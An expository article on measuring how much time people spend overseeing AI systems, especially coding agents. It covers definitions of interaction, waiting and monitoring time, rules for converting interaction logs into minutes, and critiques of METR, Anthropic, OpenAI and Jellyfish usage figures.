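# Measuring how much time people spend overseeing AI systems

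## What counts as time spent overseeing an AI system

Oversight time is the time a person spends directing, checking, approving or watching an AI system's work. This person may be a programmer who gives a coding agent a task and reads the result, a doctor at an insurance company who signs off on an algorithm's denials, or an operator who responds to queries sent by driverless cars. An agent here means an AI system that works toward a goal through many steps on its own, such as editing files or running tests, before returning a result. As agents do more of the work, supervising them takes up more of the human's job, and employers, researchers and regulators have begun to ask how much time this takes.

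A person supervising an AI system writes instructions, reads output, approves actions, waits, and glances at the running system while doing other work. The measured oversight time can change more than threefold depending on which of these activities are counted, so a figure means little until its author lists what it includes.

### Why anyone needs the number

Staffing is the clearest reason to separate time on duty from time spent handling requests. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driverless car company has about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. Dividing the staff's total weekly duty time by the number of rides gives a little under 1.8 minutes per ride. But the staff answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, so some unknown part of each shift is presumably spent waiting.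 To work out whether the same 70 people could support 6,000 cars, a planner would need to know the number of requests and how many minutes each one takes. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Anyone estimating the cost of a system that needs human approval has to know how long the reviews take. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI-assisted checks on food assistance payments in the United States, converts reviewers' time into labour cost at $40 an hour. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a cost model for software written by agents, in which the cost of human review is the number of checkpoints times their average length times an hourly rate. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on real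 projects. The model takes the average length as an input, so if that figure is 50% too low, the estimated cost of review will be too.

The choice of what to count as oversight time can greatly change estimates of how much time AI saves. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task, and GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's version. When the calculation includes that review, plus a full redo whenever the model's version fails to beat the expert's, GPT-5 is only 1.12 times faster.

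Regulators and courts want the number for another purpose, to find out whether a human took part at all. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a decision as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it (*Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026). Employers who use AI to score job applicants told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores and picked candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the employers could not consistently back this up, and that managers often seemed to rubber-stamp the low scores or never look at them.

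People do use time per case as a rough test of such claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes a lawsuit against the American insurer Cigna that cites reporting by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used an algorithm to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, reviewing all of them took about 100 hours. A judge let part of the case proceed on March 31, 2025. In Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, a Cigna spokesperson said the press had "grossly mischaracterized" the tool.

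### The components

Long before AI agents existed, Thomas Sheridan divided the job of supervising autopilots and industrial robots into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and found that these stages no longer fitted. Planning now included the initial teaching, because an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. Reviewing the finished work and waiting had each become separate stages. Four components matter most for measurement.

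*Interaction time* is time spent directly engaged with the system: prompting, reading, approving, and correcting. It includes most of what supervisors would call work, but its boundaries are unclear. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed fixed the agent's code himself because that was faster than explaining the fix. That time could count as oversight or as programming, and either choice is defensible as long as researchers state which one they made.

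*Waiting time* is time in which the person can do nothing else useful until the system finishes. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents about waits that ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes. Eleven said they switched to another work task, seven mentioned their phones or social media, and ten said they often watched the agent. One of them had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. Reading an agent's running commentary closely enough to do that counts as interacting, while staring at a progress indicator counts as waiting, although the two look the same to an observer. Park and colleagues use the label "Wait" for a stage that includes supervising other agents and watching YouTube, so it is much wider than waiting time as defined here.

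*Background monitoring* is attention a person gives to a running system while mainly doing something else. A developer in the same study described reading the agent's output for a bit, doing other things, and stopping the run if something looked badly wrong when he came back. Each look may last a few seconds, and he may look many times.

Overseeing an AI system also includes the *time lost switching back* to other work. People who leave a task need some time to get back into it when they return, a delay that psychologists call resumption lag. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents make this worse than an ordinary interruption would, because the agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so the person has two things to keep track of. This lost time is hard to measure because it is recorded as part of the other work. If a report takes 35 minutes to write when it should have taken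 30, the timesheet shows 35 minutes of report writing.

### Human time, agent time and the clock

Elapsed time is clock time from the start of a task to its end. Agent running time is the part during which the system is active. Neither measures human effort, and in long tasks the three differ widely. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes one round of work by a set of research agents on a physics problem. The round lasted 131 minutes and took 551 calls to AI models. For 26 of those minutes, a simulation ran and the agents made no calls. The system called on the human operator five times, for one decision, three approvals of high-risk actions and one interjection. The operator was present throughout, so a researcher could report either 131 minutes of oversight or only the few minutes that five short exchanges might have taken. The published figures don't show how long those exchanges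 lasted.

Agents also wait for people. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), two coding agents have paused, and their questions queue for the same person. The queue adds to elapsed time but not to human time. The same is true of the delay between an agent finishing and its user noticing. One of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed said he missed the moment an agent finished "all the time", even when he was watching for it.

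*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the energy AI systems use to produce work of economic value, is a good model for reporting all this. It records the time an expert spends working with AI on setup, prompting, monitoring, review and correction, and states that this time includes waits for the AI's output. It lists the AI's own completion time in a separate column, so readers can see that the two columns overlap and that adding them would count the waits twice.

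### One hour, four answers

An invented example illustrates the differences. A developer gives an agent a task at ten o'clock and accepts the result at eleven. In that hour she spends 12 minutes prompting and reading, 6 minutes approving actions, and 10 minutes blocked, with nothing useful to do but wait for the agent. She spends another 30 minutes on an unrelated report and a total of 2 minutes glancing from the report to the agent.

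| What "oversight time" includes | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Interaction time only (12 + 6) | 18 |
| Interaction time and background monitoring (18 + 2) | 20 |
| The above and waiting time (20 + 10) | 30 |
| Everything between start and finish (30 + 30) | 60 |

Someone redesigning the approval screen needs the 18-minute figure, since a better screen could shorten those minutes. Her employer should probably budget for 30 minutes, because she did no other work during the ten minutes she spent blocked. A client who asks when the work will be ready needs the 60-minute figure, but calling that oversight time would count half an hour of report writing as oversight. If she also lost a minute getting back into the report on each of four occasions, overseeing the agent took 34 minutes of her working time, which is not shown in any of the rows.

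The agent runs for 42 minutes of the hour if it pauses whenever she is prompting, reading or approving. Two agents following the same pattern would run for a combined 84 minutes in that hour, which is one reason agent running time is a poor measure of human effort. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed a ratio that separates human effort from agent running time. They divided the effort of interacting with a robot by the sum of that effort and the time for which the user can safely neglect the robot. For the invented hour, this gives 18 / (18 + 42), or 30%.

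### Duration, saving and attention

The minutes in the table measure only duration, though people often read them as showing how much time the AI saved or how closely the person was paying attention.

Whether an agent saved time depends on how long the same work would have taken without AI. Suppose the developer could have done the task by hand in 25 minutes. The agent saved her 7 minutes if only interaction time counts, but it took her 5 minutes longer if blocked waiting and glances count too. If the task would have taken three hours by hand, the agent saved time under all four definitions. A record of the hour doesn't show how long the task would have taken by hand, and people's own guesses can be far off. Developers in a study by the AI evaluation group METR misjudged their speedup by about 40 percentage points.

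The time people spend overseeing AI limits how much time it can save them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that a worker using AI still has to specify the task, wait for the draft and check it, so the speedup cannot exceed the unaided time divided by the sum of those three. With *GDPval*'s figures, even a model that answered instantly would make the work at most about 3.7 times faster (404/109), as long as an expert reviewed every draft at the same pace.

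The easiest way to exceed that ceiling is to stop checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The careless analyst saved 28 more minutes, but the first analyst spent that time on oversight, and the careless analyst's brief went out with the wrong figures.

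Attention is harder to measure than either. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

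Time was somewhat informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of that difference must be repair time, so it overstates how much longer the successful participants spent checking. It may be more informative that they went without typing for 62% of the task, against 43% for the others. Participants may have been checking during the stretches when a log shows no activity, or they may have been daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich remarked that nobody could tell a daydreaming operator from a focused one without a "mind probe", and the eye-tracking glasses that Dissanayake and colleagues used did not provide a reliable marker either.

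Duration is better evidence against oversight than for it. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who keeps one open for ten minutes may have studied it or may have stepped away. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the strict view that an approval step people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight, however long it takes.

### Three ways to measure

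Interaction logs, also called telemetry, are time-stamped records that software automatically makes of what its users and the system do. They capture events, such as the developer sending a prompt, the agent stopping, or the developer clicking "approve". The analyst must infer what happened between events, usually by setting an idle threshold, the longest gap that still counts as continuous attention. In the invented hour, a log of the agent alone would record the times of the prompts and approvals to the second. It would probably miss the glances, and it could not distinguish the ten blocked minutes from the thirty spent on the report.

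Direct observation fills many of those gaps. An observer, in the room or with a screen recording, can see someone reading without touching the keyboard, or opening YouTube. Park and colleagues watched each developer by shared screen for about 40 minutes and asked them to think aloud, which partly revealed what they were attending to. Without such commentary, the observer has to guess at attention from posture and cursor movement. The observer also has to assume that the session resembles an ordinary day, which is a fairly large assumption when the participant has picked a task to fit the slot and is talking throughout.

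Self-reports are people's own accounts of their time, given in a survey, a diary or an estimate per task. They can cover activity that logs and observers miss, such as thinking about the agent's work on the train home. But they record what people believe, so the actual minutes have to be inferred, and some surveys don't ask for minutes. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked professional engineers whether they felt they spent more or less time on each of six tasks. 82% said they spent less time writing code, but not how much less. When people do report minutes, their figures are often compared with figures measured another way. *GDPval*'s 109 minutes of review came from monitoring software, but its 404 minutes of unaided work came from the experts' own reports, which other reviewers then checked. The ceiling of 3.7 is therefore a self-reported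 time divided by a logged one.

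## Turning interaction logs into minutes of human attention

To turn an interaction log into minutes of human attention, the analyst picks out the events that only a human can produce, removes automated messages that look like them, groups the rest by person, uses a rule to fill the gaps between events, and merges sessions that ran at the same time. The rule for filling gaps deserves the most scrutiny, because two reasonable rules can give figures that differ by a factor of eight for the same log.

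### Finding the human events

Coding agents write detailed logs by default, and almost everything in them comes from the agent. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The average session had about 9 user requests and 101 tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command. If an analyst mistook one in eleven tool calls for a user action, the count of human actions would double.

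Keeping only the messages labeled "user" still overcounts human messages, because the software around an agent also gives that label to text no person wrote. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of agents that speed up low-level programs, counts a user message as human only after ruling out tool results, system reminders and text from Stop hooks. A Stop hook is a script that runs when the agent tries to finish and can send it back to work. Stop hooks did so 59 times in the study's nine Claude Code sessions. People wrote 162 messages across all sixteen archived sessions, so counting the hook messages as human would have raised the total by more than a third.

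Human input also appears where an analyst might not look. METR's *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline*, a published set of programs for this kind of work, warns that many messages under the assistant's label in Claude Code contain user input, such as the rejection of a proposed action. When a developer in Zhu and colleagues' data sent a message while the agent was still working, the model received it together with the next tool result. Counting only the steps that a user started would miss that message.

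Approvals are even harder to isolate, because the time logged for running a command can include the time a person took to approve it. For most Codex tool calls, Zhu and colleagues could compare the call's full duration with the time the tool was running. The difference totaled 77.8 hours over 253,391 calls. They suspect that approvals explain some of the longest delays, but the figure also includes scheduling and start-up, and some approvals are automatic. The human share could therefore be anywhere from a small part of the 77.8 hours to most of it.

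### Grouping them by person

Log identifiers usually refer to sessions or installations, neither of which corresponds one-to-one with people. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the official documentation for Claude Code's usage data, the standard user identifier is normally a random code that the program creates on first run and stores in a file on the machine. A developer with a laptop and a desktop would have two identifiers, and deleting one of the files would produce a third.

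The email address is a better identifier when the logs include it. It is missing when a company connects with a plain access key or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, and the company then has to attach its own label for each employee. Session identifiers can't reliably identify people because clearing the conversation starts a new one. An analyst who mistakes one person's sessions for different people will count too many supervisors, underestimate how much each one does, and be unable to tell when one person was working in two sessions at once.

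### Filling the gaps

Suppose one person's messages arrive at minutes 0, 4, 13, 14, 31 and 52. An analyst can set an idle threshold and proceed as follows:

1. Put the person's events in order of time.
2. Work out the gap between each event and the next.
3. Add up the gaps that are no longer than the threshold, and ignore the others.

Or the analyst can count fixed windows:

1. Divide the day into windows of equal length, such as 10 minutes.
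2. Mark every window that contains at least one human event.
3. Multiply the number of marked windows by the length of a window.

The gaps in this log are 4, 9, 1, 17 and 21 minutes. The messages fall into four ten-minute windows, which begin at minutes 0, 10, 30 and 50.

| Rule | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps of up to 5 minutes | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| Gaps of up to 15 minutes | 4 + 9 + 1 | 14 |
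| 10-minute windows | 4 × 10 | 40 |
| All gaps, with long ones cut to 15 minutes | 4 + 9 + 1 + 15 + 15 | 44 |
| First message to last | 52 − 0 | 52 |

Any of these estimates could be closest to the truth. The 5-minute threshold wrongly drops the nine-minute gap if the person spent it reading a long answer, and the 15-minute threshold wrongly counts it if she spent it making coffee. The window method counts ten minutes each for the messages at minutes 31 and 52, which is probably too long if each was a one-line reply. Its result also depends on where the windows begin: shifting them all by four minutes puts the same six messages in five windows and changes the estimate to 50 minutes.

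The two rules differ most on isolated messages. Someone who sends one prompt, reads the answer and closes the session leaves no gap to measure. The threshold rule therefore gives zero minutes, while the window rule gives ten. Such sessions are common. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session was a single request, so the median human time per session was zero seconds.

A 15-minute inactivity threshold is common. Antenna's *Code Time Metrics* describes a tool that starts a clock when a programmer clicks into the code editor and stops it after 15 minutes without activity there. The tool counts all the time a programmer spends reading a web page if they return within 15 minutes, but none of an hour spent away doing research. The threshold is a reasonable guard against absurd totals, but it has no particular connection to how long people take to read an agent's output.

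Long gaps can still produce absurd totals, so it is worth limiting them. Zhu and colleagues measured "human thinking" as the time from the last event of any kind to the user's next message. Without a limit, it averaged 7.6 hours per session, because people left sessions open for days. When they cut every gap to at most an hour, the average fell to 1.2 hours, which still includes a full hour for each night that a session stayed open. SyFI's *TraceLab*, the project's website, gives similar averages for its public data, 6.8 hours without the limit and 1.1 hours with it. Half of the gaps in the paper were shorter than 1.4 minutes, and a threshold of 5 or 15 minutes would keep all of those. But one in ten was longer than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred was longer than 13.9 hours, so the total depends almost entirely on how the analyst treats the few long gaps.

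The measurement also depends on which events mark the start and end of the gap. In the example log, suppose the agent received the first message at minute 0 and finished its answer at minute 3. The four-minute gap between the human messages then includes three minutes of agent running time, when the person may have been blocked, reading the commentary or doing something else. Zhu and colleagues' definition would count only the last minute. Counting the whole gap gives something like interaction time plus waiting time, while counting only the last minute is closer to interaction time alone, although it misses any attention the person paid while the agent was running.

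Including the agent's own messages is riskier. *claude code stats*, a small community tool, calculates "active time" by adding up gaps of 15 minutes or less between consecutive messages, apparently including the agent's. If an agent worked alone for an hour and posted a message every few minutes, the tool would then count an hour of active time, even if the user was away.

No threshold suits every kind of work, so it makes sense to calculate the total under several and publish all the results. Readers can then see how much the choice matters, for example whether the total barely changes or triples between a 5-minute and a 20-minute threshold.

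### Merging parallel sessions

People often run several agents at once, and each session usually has its own log. Adding up the time from each log can count the same minutes more than once. Suppose someone sends messages at minutes 2 and 12 in session A, and at minutes 5 and 25 in session B. With ten-minute windows, each session has two windows containing a message, so the sessions add up to 40 minutes. But both sessions include the window from minute 0 to minute 10. Counting it once leaves three windows, or 30 minutes. The error grows with the number of simultaneous sessions. If someone types something into each of six sessions every ten minutes, adding up the sessions gives six hours of activity for every hour that passes.

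To find the time spent on each session as well as the total, an analyst can split the shared windows. METR's published pipeline divides each ten-minute window equally among the sessions in which the person typed something. In the example, A and B each get 5 minutes from the first window, which they share, and 10 from their other window, so each gets 15 minutes and the total is still 30. The equal split is a convention, since one session may have received a two-word approval and the other a page of instructions.

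Merging has a less predictable effect under the threshold rule, where it can raise or lower the estimate. With a 15-minute threshold and the sessions counted separately, session A's 10-minute gap counts but session B's 20-minute gap doesn't, so the total is 10 minutes. Merging the sessions first puts the messages at minutes 2, 5, 12 and 25. The gaps of 3, 7 and 13 minutes all count, which more than doubles the estimate to 23 minutes. With a 20-minute threshold, merging would instead lower the estimate from 30 minutes to 23. The merged figure is the right one in both cases, because the threshold is meant to apply to the person's attention, and the person has only one stream of it.

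### METR's transcript study

*Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (Amy Deng, METR, 2026) is the most detailed published use of the window rule. Deng wanted to know whether transcripts could be a cheaper alternative to experiments that compare work with and without AI, which have become expensive because people now give up so much by working without it. The study used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff generated in January 2026, excluding any with confidential information.

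For each person and day, Deng calculated a time savings factor, which is the estimated time the work would have taken without AI divided by the estimated time it took with AI. Deng estimated the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many sessions were active.

GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output without AI. GPT-4o had first shortened long transcripts by summarising what the agent had done, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5's instructions were to allow no time for work that the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up the agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

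Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four METR staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another 8 from only the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The judge's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But nobody timed an engineer doing the tasks by hand, so the two sets of estimates could be close to each other and still be wrong in the same direction.

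The research group Epoch AI later adapted the method to code contributions to OpenAI's Codex and found a similar weakness. Three judge models estimated how many hours each contribution would take. They ranked the contributions in nearly the same order, but for the median contribution the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

The seven people's results in Deng's study differed widely:

| Staff member | Hours a day using Claude Code | Active days | Average main agents running | Time savings factor |
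|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.32 | 26 | 2.32 | 11.62 |
| B | 4.05 | 19 | 1.52 | 6.34 |
| C | 3.87 | 18 | 1.40 | 5.08 |
| D | 1.98 | 11 | 1.17 | 3.90 |
| E | 2.99 | 20 | 1.19 | 3.33 |
| F | 3.19 | 20 | 1.26 | 3.15 |
| G | 1.26 | 11 | 1.05 | 2.11 |

Including uncertainty from day-to-day variation, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. Deng calls them a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made each person, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. One staff member labelled eight code changes and wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. The judge's time estimates were also longer than the humans' for most of the 34 labels, partly because it treated tasks as successful when the user had simply quit, and partly because staff are faster than a typical engineer at the tasks they specialise in.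 The judge also processed each transcript separately, so it could count work that a later session undid.

Even a correct factor would apply only to the part of the day spent with the agent. In Deng's example, someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours is 2.5 times as productive over the day. In a follow-up on task substitution, METR (2026) started from an estimate that tasks take 80% less time when people use Claude and calculated that this implied a gain in output of around 17%. METR thought even that figure was probably too high, because the savings came from the specific queries people had brought to Claude.

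Deng asked several staff, at the end of the working day or the start of the next, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. All their answers were below the estimates from the logs, and most were below the 90% confidence interval. Deng takes this as further evidence that the judge overestimates. It may be, but the staff were also guessing how long the tasks would have taken without Claude Code, so we can't tell from the disagreement alone whose estimates were closer.

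The second column of the table is more interesting for oversight time than the last. Staff member A's 11.32 hours a day correspond to about 68 ten-minute windows, each with at least one typed message. The transcripts don't show how much attention A gave the agents in those windows. A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and sometimes left agents to run for one to three hours while starting others. If A gave the agents two minutes of attention in each window, the total would be under two and a half hours. If A was reading, planning and checking throughout, even 11 hours could be too low.

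This uncertainty also affects the savings factor and can undermine Deng's upper bound. If A's real oversight time was half the logged figure, the factor would be about 23 instead of 11.62. The ratio is especially fragile when little human time is involved. The most extreme transcript contained two human messages, and the judge estimated that the work would take 785 minutes without AI, for a factor of 196. That implies about 4 minutes of human time, a figure that comes from splitting shared windows among sessions, not from observing what A was doing.

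### What current tools export

Many teams will use whatever their software reports rather than build any of this. Claude Code can export "active time" in seconds, which Anthropic's documentation defines as the time someone spends actively using the program, excluding idle time. Its "user" part covers keyboard interactions, and its "cli" part covers time when the program runs tools or the model generates a response.

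The total therefore mixes human time with machine time. In the hypothetical hour from the previous section, the developer spent 18 minutes interacting with an agent that ran for the other 42. Her total active time could approach 60 minutes, even though she spent half the hour writing an unrelated report. Estimates of oversight based on this metric should use only the "user" part.

The documentation doesn't make clear how much reading time the "user" part includes. It gives typing and reading responses as examples of user activity, but describes the label as being for keyboard interactions. It also doesn't specify how long a person can go without pressing a key before the program treats them as idle. Ten minutes spent studying a proposed change might therefore count in full, in part or hardly at all. Time spent reviewing the same change in a browser presumably doesn't count, since the person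 isn't using Claude Code.

The event log is more useful to an analyst who wants to choose the rule. It can record the time and length of every prompt, with the text hidden by default. It also records every decision about whether the agent may use a tool, and the source of that decision. The sources "config" and "hook" mean that software decided, whereas sources such as "user_temporary" and "user_reject" normally mean that a person did. However, in sessions that run without the usual interactive screen, a rule that the user saved earlier can produce the "user" labels each time it applies, so one human click may look like dozens of approvals.

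An optional tracing feature, still in beta, also records how long each action waited for permission, which measures delay rather than human attention. If an agent asks to run a command at 12:05 and the developer approves it after lunch at 12:50, the recorded wait is 45 minutes, though the decision may have taken five seconds. The waits are still useful for measuring how much of the elapsed time agents spend idle.

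Other products export only counts. GitHub's *Copilot CLI activity now included in usage metrics totals and feature breakdowns* (2026) lists totals for user-initiated interactions and for lines of code added and deleted. AWS reports the number of chat messages "sent to and from" its assistant Amazon Q, so the total includes the AI's answers as well as the user's questions. To convert these totals to minutes, someone has to assume how long an average interaction takes, which is usually what they were trying to find out.

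Anyone planning to use full transcripts should start saving them early, because Claude Code deletes those older than 30 days unless the user or employer changes the setting.

### Which way the errors go

Some activities push a log-based estimate up and others push it down. The table assumes a 15-minute idle threshold or ten-minute windows.

| What happens | Idle threshold | Windows |
|---|---|---|
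| The person reads for 25 minutes between two messages | Too low (0 minutes) | Too low (20 minutes or so) |
| The person reviews the work for an hour in another program | Too low | Too low |
| The person approves actions on a phone that writes to a different log | Too low | Too low |
| An agent writes a message under the "user" label | Usually too high | Too high if nobody typed in that window |
| The person leaves the session open and returns after 12 minutes | Too high | Up to 10 minutes too high for each message |
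| The person leaves the session open overnight | No error from the absence | No error from the absence |
| The person sends one short message and leaves | Too low (0 minutes) | Probably too high (10 minutes) |

Failing to count time spent reading without typing is probably the most serious of these errors for judging the quality of oversight. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who dealt with a hidden defect went without typing for more of the task than those who missed it. An idle threshold short enough to exclude coffee breaks may therefore also exclude some of the most careful checking, and a manager who compared two employees by the resulting times could easily rate the less careful one higher.

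Software developers often review an agent's changes in another program, such as an editor or a code-hosting website. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers for *SWE-chat*, and they warn that session times leave out the time people spend coding before or after a session. Adding logs from the editor, the website and phone approvals would recover some of the missing time, provided that every log identifies the person in the same way and all the clocks agree.

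Counting agent-written messages as human is the main source of overestimates, and people with the most elaborate set-ups produce the most of these messages. A single stray one at 3 a.m. adds ten minutes of apparent work. Staff member A, for example, used a technique that feeds an agent the same prompt file in a loop. Users can also have one Claude Code session start others, and the prompts it writes may be impossible to tell apart from typed ones. Deng checked 100 randomly chosen "human-typed" messages from METR's most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

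These errors don't reliably cancel, and an analyst can't work out their net size from the log alone. Calculating a correction takes a second measurement of the same people, such as the observer studies that hospitals have used to check their audit logs. The correction may not last, because the errors change with people's habits. If a team switches from reading changes in the terminal to reading them on GitHub, its logged oversight time will fall even if it spends just as long checking them.

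## Judging the figures that product logs report

Most people who need a figure for oversight time will take it from a published study rather than analyse logs themselves. The companies that sell coding agents have the largest samples, and Anthropic and OpenAI published usage studies in 2026. Almost every duration in those studies is the time an agent spent running, while human actions mostly appear as counts, so it helps to check whether a figure measures human time before using it.

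### Turn length

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other software built on Anthropic's models. The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work on a message and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

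Both figures measure how long the agent works. A person may well sit through a 45-second turn, but presumably few people sit through a 45-minute one. Turn length also excludes the time between turns, when the person reads the answer and decides what to write next, so neither figure would change if every user started spending twice as long checking finished work.

The figures can also change without any change in people's habits. Faster models shorten turns, and so do subagents, extra agents that the main one starts to run parts of a task in parallel.

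Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics to engineering teams, has similar data from its customers. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives a median turn length of 1 minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its formula adds one to the minutes between start and end, so 1 minute is the lowest possible result, even for a five-second turn. The long runs include a lot of idling. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

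Jellyfish also reports "supervision", the share of a turn's time in which the human is active. Supervision was 30% or less in 9% of the shorter turns and in 83% of the longest. The measure appears to depend on typing, so the share would fall as the agent runs longer even if the person did the same things. Three minutes of typing is 60% of a five-minute turn and 3% of a 100-minute one. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people neglect long runs.

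### Twenty hours a week

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Its introduction reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. According to a footnote, this figure measures how long the program was running, regardless of how much of that time the user spent at the keyboard.

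Those 20 hours could involve very different amounts of human time. In the invented hour from the first section, the developer interacted for 18 minutes and the agent ran for 42. At that ratio, 20 hours of running time would involve about 8.6 hours of interaction. But someone who starts a four-hour job every evening and goes home would also reach 20 hours by Friday, with only a few minutes of typing.

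The footnote doesn't specify whether two agents running side by side for an hour count as one hour or two. That could matter for a fair number of people, since Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of OpenAI Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

The June study also reports how much the agent writes, which sets a rough limit on how much users could read. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words in each. Reading all of it at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes a turn, but nobody knows how much of it people read. Sessions in which the user seemed to be an expert produced about 3,200 words per prompt, against 600 for novices, so experts either read far more or skip far more.

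Some published hours are estimates of how long a human would have needed to do work that an AI did. Johnston and colleagues report a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who submitted at least one request for a task estimated to take an experienced human more than eight hours. Epoch AI made the same kind of estimate for contributors to Codex and found that 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 contained over 24 hours of work.

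### What an interruption shows

Anthropic's February study also measured how people's habits differ with experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. It suggests that their higher interruption rate may reflect "active monitoring" by people with a better sense of when to intervene.

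An interruption is good evidence that the person was paying attention at that moment, but it doesn't show how long they had been. A developer who stops an agent after 20 minutes may have followed its work throughout or started looking five seconds earlier. For the 91% of turns without an interruption, the log doesn't show whether anyone was watching.

There are several other ways to get from 5% to 9%:

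- New users see more requests for approval, because that is the default setting. They can refuse a bad command when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. The total number of objections might not rise with experience at all.
- Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic raises this possibility itself.
- Longer turns leave more time for an interruption. If experienced users' turns ran 1.8 times as long, they would interrupt no more often per minute of agent time than new users.
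- The people with 750 sessions may have been different from the start. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

The reasons for interrupting don't establish whether users were actively monitoring the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which fits active monitoring well. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and some of those users were probably just tired of waiting. In 5%, the user changed the requirements, which someone can decide to do without watching the screen. These percentages combine new and experienced users, so they can't explain the difference between the two groups. A better test would compare interruptions per minute of running time, only in sessions with full auto-approval.

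I therefore take the 9% as evidence that many experienced users still check on their agents, but not as evidence that they spend more time watching them than beginners do.

Interruptions are also a small part of how people push back. Baumann and colleagues analysed public Claude Code sessions and found that 45.7% of prompt turns contained a correction, rejection or failure report. Including interruptions raised the share only to 50.2%. The study's users and classification differ from Anthropic's, but people evidently object mostly in other ways, often by sending an ordinary message after the agent has stopped.

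### Who and what the vendor can see

Each of these studies covers one company's product or customers, and mostly software development. The users also change during the study. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so existing users could all have let the agent run longer while newcomers with short turns kept the median turn at 45 seconds. The June study leaves out use through other companies' code editors and automated use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

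An AI model does much of the classification. In the February study, Claude classified 73% of tool calls made through Anthropic's general-purpose interface for developers as having a human involved in some way. Manual checks showed that it sometimes classified calls this way when no human was involved, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

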